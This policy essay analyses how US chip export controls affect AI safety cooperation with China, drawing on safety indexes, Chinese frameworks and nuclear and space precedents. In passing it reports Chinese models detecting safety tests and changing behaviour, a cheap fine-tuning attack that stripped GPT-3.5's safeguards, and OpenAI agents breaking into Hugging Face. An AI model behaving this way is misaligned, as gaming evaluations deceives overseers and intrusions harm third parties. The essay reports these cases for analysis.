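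### Where China has no seat

Chinese organisations have had less success joining practical work that Americans organise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024, with the United States among its members and China left out. Its members share research and try to agree on how to test advanced models. They have also run a trial testing exercise together, using software from Britain and Singapore. Bessent hopes to do some of the same work with China.

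When the network began, China had no obvious institution to send. Three months later, China created an association that partly removed this excuse for leaving it out. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name could make it harder to justify leaving China out, since measurement is a technical subject, or it could mean that members now care more about competing.

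China's absence from the network matters more for testing than for general knowledge. In 2024, both countries supported the interim International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on AI's dangers. A Chinese engineer can read the report without belonging to the network, but it does not explain why two laboratories testing the same model got different results.

Project Glasswing is a harder case because its members share a dangerous tool. Anthropic set up the project in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. By July it included 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none from China. Amodei also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, calls Chinese access "politically radioactive"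 in the United States.

Anthropic had a good reason to refuse access, since a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But the exclusion also harms safety. Chinese hospitals and power companies benefit when a Glasswing member repairs software they also use, but nobody in the project is responsible for checking software made in China. Members could reduce that gap by reporting any flaws they find to Chinese software makers, without giving anyone in China the model.

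The exclusion did not stop Beijing from agreeing to official AI talks the following month. It may have made talks more attractive, because Chinese officials could see that American companies had a powerful new tool that China had no access to. This gives some support to McGuire's argument about pressure, though Beijing agreed only to talk.

### Whether Track II reaches Washington

Unofficial dialogues may have survived partly because they have little influence on American policy. China Focus argues that the researchers who attend Track II meetings and the advisers who brief Congress on AI work in "largely separate professional worlds". Foundations concerned with AI safety fund the researchers, while government contracts and donors close to the defence industry support the advisers. The essay gives no figure for how many people belong to both groups.

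It also weakens its own claim by saying that IDAIS gets its authority from participants who advise their governments. Bengio and Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes about American policy and convenes Track II dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The study by Bucknall and colleagues had co-authors from RAND, which advises the American government, and the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, who wrote about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in 2024, had held senior national security posts under Obama and Biden.

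These examples show that some people work in both groups, but they are prominent and may be exceptions. Researchers could test the claim by comparing the participants in Track II meetings with the witnesses at congressional hearings on China and AI. For now, the claim is more plausible for the Trump administration than for its predecessor, because many of the Americans with experience of both served under Democratic presidents.

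The claim is better supported for institutions than for people. China Focus points out that there is no procedure for passing the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. An official drafting a definition of an AI incident for the new channel with Beijing might never see the one that experts from both countries have already discussed. The essay suggests appointing people to pass Track II results to the standards bodies in each country, which would require no change to the chip controls.

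Chinese participants usually have more direct access to their government. China's safety association includes two research organisations with direct government ties, so an idea from a meeting can reach a ministry quickly. These ties also make Western researchers unsure whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or an official position, which limits the joint projects they are willing to take on.

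## Safety practices in China under the controls

Chinese regulators and developers adopted more safety practices after October 2022 than before. Beijing issued rules for generative AI in 2023, and standards bodies, companies and research institutes have since added frameworks and promises that cover many of the dangers Western researchers worry about. However, the binding rules deal mainly with content, the measures against catastrophic dangers are mostly voluntary, and Chinese companies disclose far less safety testing than the leading American ones.

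The chip controls may have done harm despite this growth. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls, and until then Chinese regulators had little generative AI to regulate. Without the controls, they would probably have written many of the same rules, and perhaps more. A better test is whether Chinese practice has the gaps that critics of the controls would predict, such as a refusal to use American ideas or a shortage of testing that requires chips.

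### Rules, frameworks and promises

China's strictest requirements came early, with the Interim Measures of 2023. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures as the basis for checks for prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material before and after a model's release. Sheehan explains that experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards for the tests that developers must pass.

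*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes passages from one of those standards, from 2024, that are more specific about prohibited content than about dangerous abilities. Providers must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. They must also be cautious with models that can "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", a concern that safety researchers abroad share, but the quoted text sets no test for those abilities.

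| Date | Step | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding | Prohibited and politically sensitive content |
| 2024 | Security requirements for generative AI | Technical standard that supports mandatory testing | Content, with a warning about deception and self-replication |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Guidance | General principles |
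| December 2024 | Safety commitments by 17 companies | Voluntary | Safeguards similar to those in foreign pledges |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | No power over developers | Contact with foreign institutions |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Graded levels of risk |
| Late 2025 | AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Part of a law, but adds no duties | AI development and safety |
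| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Risks from training data to supply chains |
| November 2026 | World Internet Conference report | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control |

The later steps came closer to foreign safety research but had less legal force. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first national framework in September 2024. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) summarises it as principles and guidelines, mainly for private companies. According to CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025), the second version, published a year later, refined the risk categories and introduced graded levels.

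The third version came out on 14 September 2026, six days before the New York talks. TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). It puts more weight than the first two versions on matching precautions to the level of risk, according to the broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on").

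China has mostly passed up chances to turn such guidance into law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new legal requirements. TC260's guidelines on AI ethics and safety, published in May 2026, also create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, the same month that Washington tightened the chip controls again. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the organisers presented the commitments as a domestic initiative, although they closely resembled pledges that companies were making elsewhere.

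The companies' record since then has been weaker. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that signed the separate Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

Research institutes have gone further than most companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier systems, and also released results from their own tests. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of such institutes, cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

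The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-founded international organisation, announced in March 2026 that it would publish a yearly report on frontier AI safety. The first, published in November, is the committee report that MacCarthy took as a sign of Beijing's readiness to discuss frontier dangers. The committee's interest in these dangers predates the new talks between Washington and Beijing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes an earlier report, from November 2025, that proposed managing frontier risks through the United Nations, six months before Trump and Xi agreed to open an AI dialogue.

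### How developers compare

The broadest comparison of Chinese and American companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores. Scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

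| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
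| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies score 0.74 on average and the five American ones 1.78. The Chinese companies do worst in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks before release, and all three failed it. They do better on current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and incident handling. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than both Meta and xAI in that category, and reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected.

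This is roughly what one would expect from companies that do little more than Chinese regulators require. The reviewers also attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation, and described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

The scores measure disclosure better than they measure testing. The institute relied mostly on public documents, and only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, answered its questionnaire. A company that gave its test results to a regulator but published nothing would score badly. The indicators also include participation in reporting schemes run by the G7 and the European Union, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing and co-chairs the World Internet Conference's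 AI committee.

But unpublished tests probably don't fill the whole gap. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that regular specialist testing was still missing in several areas, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CNR. He named contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's safeguards.

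The tests that do exist may also be too easy to fool. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, one of the few independent laboratories that systematically test Chinese models, found some that recognised a safety test and adjusted their behaviour. American developers face the same problem, but outside testers have built most of their tools around American models, so they are less likely to catch it in Chinese ones.

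Some companies have done more since the institute stopped collecting evidence. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September and October 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Kimi had new curbs on its use for cyberattacks. These curbs address a weakness that British and American testers had found in Kimi K3 only months earlier. It is too soon to say whether the new measures work.

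### Why China adopted these practices

Political control best explains the binding rules. The 2024 standard lists content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main risks of generative AI, beginning with incitement to subvert state power. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Companies have the same priorities. At a conference in November 2026, Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, called content safety a prominent problem, according to Science and Technology Daily. A government with these aims would have regulated chatbots with or without US limits on chip sales.

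Other measures respond to ordinary worries about public safety. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a ban on AI "partners" for minors and plans for eight standards on AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. The standards deal mainly with practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but their limits on an agent's autonomy and provisions for human intervention suggest some concern about losing control.

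Fear of an agent called OpenClaw sped up this work, and Washington did not have to persuade the Chinese bodies involved. China's national cyber emergency team wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide to using the software safely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Foreign ideas have had more influence on the voluntary measures. The 2024 company commitments resemble foreign ones, Shanghai AI Lab's risk management process draws on international practice, and the World Internet Conference's report uses Western terms. Sheehan says that China's AI policy community readily learns from American policy and adapts it. This borrowing is hard to reconcile with the claim that a country under export controls will refuse its rival's safety advice.

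Chinese institutions tend to adopt these ideas under a Chinese or United Nations label, as with the company commitments. This fits a milder version of the distrust argument, in which distrust affects who can propose a practice more than whether China adopts it. Washington would then lose influence and credit, but the practice could still spread. Relabeling would not help with joint limits or inspections, which need American participation and so cannot lose their American label.

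China also wants a say in the world's rules for AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this is probably the main reason the government backs the China AI Safety and Development Association, since the leaders' first priority at home is using AI for economic growth. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. No major Western democracy is a member.

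Frameworks can earn this kind of recognition quickly. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 highlighted both China's second framework and the commitments of the 17 companies, according to China Daily. But a government that mainly wants standing abroad gains more from publishing a framework than from paying for difficult tests at home, which may partly explain why China has more frameworks than difficult tests. Export controls do not remove this motive and may even strengthen it, because a country that cannot rely on its rival's technology has more reason to want to help write the rules.

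### Whether scarce computing power cut safety testing

The most direct evidence that chip controls harm safety comes from Chinese developers. Several people at the World AI Conference in July 2026 told Graylin that American restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing and evaluation. They argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips.

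They may be right, but they have an interest in saying so because they want the chips. The same visit also produced evidence for a different explanation. Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, which their developers already consider burdensome. A laboratory with that attitude might use any extra chips to make its models more capable.

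Many of the safety practices missing in China require no chips. The Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for not publishing a full safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy. Writing these takes staff time and willing managers, so a shortage of computing power hardly justifies their absence. Testing for dangerous abilities may need more computing power, because a serious test can require running a model many times on long tasks.

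The companies with the worst access to chips do not score lowest on the index, which is rough evidence that chip shortages are not the main cause of weak testing. Z.ai is on the Entity List, while the US government has licensed Alibaba to buy Nvidia's H200, yet their overall scores are almost identical and both failed risk assessment. Mistral, a French company that faces no such controls, came last, and xAI, an American company, scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

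This comparison has weaknesses. Few licensed H200s reached Alibaba or anyone else in China, and both companies can rent computing power abroad. Two companies with the lowest possible grade may also differ in ways the grade does not capture. Still, low scores among companies with free access to chips suggest that management and regulation matter a great deal.

Changes over time don't clearly show the effect of the controls either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Z.ai fell from a D to a D-, DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, and Alibaba stayed at D-. The US government tightened some of its chip export rules in that period and relaxed others. xAI, which faced no export controls, also fell from a D to an F.

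The growing number of Chinese safety papers is weak evidence about what companies do before a release, because universities and institutes can write papers while companies neglect to test their products. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year before May 2024, when two rounds of chip controls were already in force.

The controls may also take up engineers' time. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories spend considerable effort adapting their models to domestic chips, which practitioners estimate are about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Some of those engineers could otherwise have worked on safety. Chinese companies do not publish how they divide computing power and staff between safety and other work, so researchers cannot determine how much testing the controls have displaced. They can say only that the controls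 may have reduced testing that was already limited.

### Whether the controls encouraged open-weight models

The controls may also have affected safety by encouraging Chinese companies to release open-weight models. A developer short of chips has reason to build models that need less computing power. It also has reason to let others run them, because serving millions of users takes chips too. Few people can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 at home, for example, because even at four bits per parameter it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H200 chips. But a foreign cloud company with plenty of chips can offer the model to customers without using any of Moonshot's.

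In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such an effect on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that programmers make to modify it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 14.3 per hundred Chinese-linked language-model projects, compared with 1.2 per hundred American-linked ones. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power.

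Comparing the two countries helps to rule out a worldwide surge of interest in AI as the explanation, but not events that mattered more in China. ChatGPT appeared soon after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released its V3 model within weeks of the December 2024 controls. Chinese programmers might have rushed to copy language-model projects after either event even without the controls. Forks also measure what programmers do with existing projects, not why companies release their models, which is the question relevant to safety. Jin and colleagues accordingly describe an association and do not claim to have proved causation.

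The evidence on efficiency is more convincing. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with little computing power, as one would expect engineers to do in a shortage. But an efficient model does not have to be open, and a company could keep its efficiency gains secret.

China also had reasons to favour openness before the chip controls. The government encouraged open and collaborative innovation in its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and made open-source code a priority in the five-year plan it adopted in 2021. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, replies that containment began before 2022, and traces China's approach partly to the American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei that began in 2018. The 2021 plan could be a response to those sanctions, but the 2015 strategy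 came before them.

Commercial motives also affect whether Chinese laboratories release their models openly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that a free model can bring publicity to an obscure laboratory. Technicians at Moonshot said their researchers preferred open models because of what they could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. ByteDance releases some models openly and keeps others closed. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that Alibaba had kept certain models more closed for business reasons. These companies all work under American chip controls but make different choices, so the controls cannot be the deciding factor.

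Open models serve Beijing's interests by carrying Chinese technology into other countries, and Premier Li Qiang promoted openness at the World Internet Conference's summit in November 2026. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) describes a former Google scientist in Uganda who built a farming adviser on Alibaba's Qwen because it was cheaper, easier to customise and better at Ugandan languages. The controls probably strengthened China's preference for open models without creating it. Because the state and many companies now have other reasons for that preference, selling China more chips would probably not reverse it.

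### What open release does to safeguards

A little further training can undo a model's safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adjust through its own service. The same attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, which users can download. Gomes concludes that restricting open models would leave much of the problem in place.

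That is true of the attack, but it understates how much developers differ in their ability to respond. OpenAI can monitor customers who adjust its models, block them, or withdraw the service, while the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have their own copies.

Chinese developers acknowledge that open models can be harder to keep safe. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, said at the November 2026 summit that a company cannot recall an open model or repair it at any time, as it can a closed one, according to Guangming Online's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026) ("From 'fasten your seat belt' to 'people first': the 2026 Wuzhen Summit focuses on AI safety"). He added that open models lack external protection and that other developers may get round their safeguards. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said that closed models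 have safety problems too, but that openness may make them worse. His colleagues try to reduce the danger by limiting some abilities of the models they release. This is more promising than adding refusals that users can remove, although further training might restore some of those abilities.

Open models can also improve safety. Loke notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 after an American closed model would not help with cyber defence. Outside researchers can examine an open model without its developer's permission.

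So far Beijing has accepted the risks of open-weight release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable danger. They may be stricter with later models, but even strict rules would not apply to models already released. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that China may introduce rules that depend on a model's level of risk. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering export restrictions on the most advanced models, but in October Concordia AI judged that China's new AI export controls would not end open-weight release.

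## Precedents from nuclear weapons and space

The chip controls are only four years old, too recent to show how restrictions and work on safety affect each other over decades. The United States has a much longer history of withholding nuclear weapons technology and space technology from rivals whose accidents it also feared.

| Rival and period | What Washington withheld | What it shared | Who did the sharing | Result |
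|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949–1991 | Arms, nuclear technology, advanced computers and machine tools | Crisis messages, mutual limits, the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons | Diplomats, defence officials and scientists | A hotline, a partial test ban and missile treaties |
| China's nuclear programme, from 1982 | Coded locks and other help with weapon safety | Methods of guarding nuclear material | Weapons laboratories, then civilian institutes and universities | Weapons laboratories lost contact in 1999; civilian work went on |
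| China's space programme, from 2011 | Nearly all joint work with NASA | Warnings of possible collisions | The US military and NASA | Warnings now go both ways; China has its own space station |

### Arms control under an embargo

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the nearest Cold War equivalent of the chip controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to agree on what they would refuse to sell to the Soviet bloc, and ran it until 1994. Its lists covered arms and nuclear technology as well as civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools.

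The Soviet Union made agreements with the United States despite the embargo. In 1963 the two governments set up a hotline for messages in a crisis and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They signed their first agreements limiting missiles in 1972.

When arms control stalled, the cause was usually something other than technology restrictions. In January 1980, President Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by tightening controls on high-technology exports to the Soviet Union and asking the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty. Beijing has likewise broken off talks because of disputes over Taiwan, but so far not because of chip restrictions.

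However, CoCom may have caused less resentment than the chip controls. The Soviet Union had little Western high technology to lose in 1949, whereas Chinese AI companies had built their businesses on American chips by the time the United States cut them off.

### Whether agreement needed a missile crisis

McGuire credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 with making American-Soviet nuclear agreements possible. He writes that earlier negotiations had produced "zero substantive results".

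His claim is nearly right if it covers only signed, two-country agreements on nuclear weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union were among the twelve countries that signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions there. They and Britain also stopped nuclear testing from late 1958 until Moscow resumed in September 1961. Scientific contact began even earlier. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Moscow was at first suspicious of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology but soon joined in, and conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958 brought thousands of scientists together.

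Work on the test ban also began before the crisis. In August 1962 Washington and London proposed a treaty that left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect without inspectors on Soviet soil. Moscow rejected it, then accepted nearly the same terms eleven months later. Fear of war may well explain why Moscow changed its mind, but the proposal came out of four years of argument about how to detect tests. Without that work, the governments would have had much less of a treaty ready when they became willing to sign one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" before they need the planned AI incident channel.

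The episode gives little support to McGuire's own plan. By October 1962, CoCom's export controls had been in force for more than a decade without pushing Moscow into an agreement. If the crisis then led Moscow to agree, it did so through shared fear rather than economic pressure.

China has also accepted a serious nuclear limit without a missile crisis. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, after conducting about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. The treaty therefore preserved a large American advantage, and Hecker thinks the shortage of test data still limits the sophistication of Chinese warheads. A Chinese weapons scientist told him in 1994 that Beijing would sign, but only after a few more tests.

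Neither country has ratified the treaty, and American officials have since accused China of conducting very small tests, though Hecker treats the accusations as unconfirmed. Still, China agreed to stop testing while it was far behind, apparently because it had learned enough to build the arsenal it wanted. It is hard to say what would count as enough for a country developing AI.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

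Each side gave something up under the test ban. Permissive action links raise a different problem because one side had this safety technology and the other could use it.

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the arming circuit until someone enters a code held by a higher authority, so a rogue officer or a thief cannot set off the weapon. Americans had good reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons, since an unauthorised launch might have hit an American city.

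The United States therefore let the Soviet Union learn about the locks. RAND describes this as sharing the technology, though the Soviets at first received mainly the idea. American officials described the locks publicly in late 1962, partly so that Soviet specialists would hear of them. Soviet engineers could then build their own without seeing the inside of an American weapon.

China asked for the same help, but the US Department of Energy refused. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, and he brought home a request for the lock technology. The department said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow the US to share it. This reason looks weak, because the treaty mainly forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew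 thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The refusal may not even have kept the technology from China. By 1994 Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos, suspected that Russia had supplied it. He and his colleagues also concluded that China relied on careful handling to prevent accidents, because its warheads apparently lacked some built-in protections. One was "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear blast if the explosive around the core goes off by accident at a single point.

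The treaty was a better reason for refusing Pakistan, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Washington also feared that locks would encourage higher readiness there. RAND adds that Washington had little history of expert contact with either China or Pakistan, and suggests that engaging Chinese AI specialists now could make later cooperation possible.

That advice is sensible, but Hecker's account shows that contact between scientists isn't enough without government permission. By 1994 Chinese weapons scientists had toured three American nuclear laboratories and made overtures about weapon safety, but the State Department still restricted the joint programme to nonproliferation and guarding nuclear materials.

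### The laboratory exchanges

The joint programme grew out of sixteen years of visits, many of them arranged by Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with close ties to China's weapons programme. In 1994 Yang advised Hecker that there should be "no mixing" of scientific and official visits. Hecker could deal directly with the academy that designs China's warheads if he came as a scientist, but had to go through the defence commission in Beijing if he came as an official.

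Officials from six parts of the US government oversaw the American laboratories' work with China. They worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker says Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons designers because of this supervision.

The programme still produced results. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how to combine equipment and record-keeping into a system to prevent the theft of nuclear material.

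The exchanges ended because of an investigation that was initially about satellites. In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to examine whether American companies had given China missile technology. The committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories after learning that in 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. The Cox Report of 1999 concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs.

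A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, and thought this had probably sped up its weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might help with safety and nonproliferation. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Unlike the panel, he is defending his own record, because he directed the laboratory for most of that period.

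American agencies and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and Beijing formally ended it. When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The Bush administration was willing to say only that it had been legal, and neither it nor any later administration sent the letter.

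The general's condition was partly about honour. Chinese media had widely reported the Cox allegations, and a former head of the weapons academy told Hecker that the allegations had badly damaged him and the general personally. Other weapons pioneers felt wounded when even friends and relatives seemed to believe their achievements were stolen.

Work with civilian organisations recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. Universities took over some of the more sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on preventing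 nuclear terrorism.

Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down again, but experts from both countries met at the training centre in July 2026, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

These substitutes were further from the most dangerous work. Hecker was told that only about 100 of the weapons academy's 20,000 employees worked on guarding nuclear material and related tasks. He believes Chinese weapons sites learned better security from the country's civilian institutes, but he lost the direct contact that would have let him check. Meanwhile, the academy continued to work with Russian weapons laboratories, mostly on weapons science.

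### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress restricted contact with China's space programme ahead of cooperation that the Obama administration was planning. Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, objected to the plans, partly because of China's human rights record. Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* describes the resulting provision as a set of "speedbumps".

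The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless it certifies to Congress that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. Congress later required the FBI to review each certification. *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) presents the cases for and against it. Dan Hart, a former space executive, points out that NASA had to follow this procedure even to let American scientists study Moon rocks collected by a Chinese probe. He says the extra work and political risk discourage the agency from proposing joint projects at all.

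Dean Cheng, who wants to keep the amendment, replies that it still allows plenty of contact. NASA can meet Chinese officials at multilateral events, and the amendment does not cover the US weather agency or the armed forces. A military unit that tracks objects in orbit regularly warns China of possible collisions.

For years these collision warnings went mostly in one direction. In 2021 China's space station moved to avoid a SpaceX Starlink satellite that was due to pass within a kilometre of it. China complained to the United Nations. The United States replied that China had never contacted it about the danger and that it had not found a significant risk of collision, according to The Space Review.

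In October 2025 China's space agency contacted NASA first, telling it to leave its satellite where it was while China moved its own. A Space.com article, *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*, suggests that China had become better at tracking objects in orbit. Both countries were also launching large numbers of satellites, so both had more to lose from debris. It also helped that American agencies were better organised. Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026) reports that they had agreed on one main channel, so that messages from several agencies would no longer confuse the Chinese. The AI incident channel could easily have the same problem if several agencies send messages.

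Cooperation that requires joint engineering has fared worse. In November 2025 China found damage, apparently from debris, to a spacecraft docked at its Tiangong station. The crew came home in the next crew's spacecraft, which left three astronauts without a safe way back until China launched a replacement about ten days later. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* notes that an American capsule could not have docked with the station, because the two countries use different docking mechanisms. Unlike a warning, which rivals can email to each other, a shared docking system takes years of work that must be done before an emergency.

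The amendment cannot have created China's space station project, because, as Cheng points out, China had included a station in the human spaceflight plan it adopted in 1992. But a Chinese vice minister had expressed interest in joining the International Space Station in 2007, and the amendment removed one possible reason to delay or shrink China's own station. Hart thinks exclusion strengthened China's resolve. Hung notes in *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?* that China launched a permanent station ten years after the amendment passed. China is now also planning a lunar base with its own group of partner countries.

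The amendment has lasted through Republican and Democratic control of Congress, and the pressure is for stricter enforcement, as in the Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026). At a George Washington University debate that The Space Review reported, Cheng argued that space cooperation usually follows better relations rather than causing them. His example is the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975, which he called "a product of détente".

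### What separated success from failure

The breaks in safety work in these cases mostly began in Washington, where officials and members of Congress feared that contact would leak technology. The Jeremiah panel's findings on espionage show that this fear had some basis. None of the safety work ended because a rival was angry about an export control. In the nuclear and space cases, containment more often made Americans unwilling to engage, whereas the usual argument about chips is that it makes China unwilling.

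Beijing formally ended the laboratory exchanges in response to a public accusation of theft, so the closest parallel in AI is the American charge of September 2026 that six Chinese companies had copied American models. Beijing kept talking after that charge, but any serious technical exchange would need the engineers at those companies, and they may be as slow to forgive as the weapons scientists were.

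Contact survived best where the information was narrow and both sides clearly needed it. A collision warning, for example, gives a time and a place but doesn't teach anyone how to build a rocket. Having several institutions that could do the work also helped. Civilian institutes continued when the weapons laboratories could not, and the US military could send collision warnings when Congress might have made it difficult for NASA to do so.

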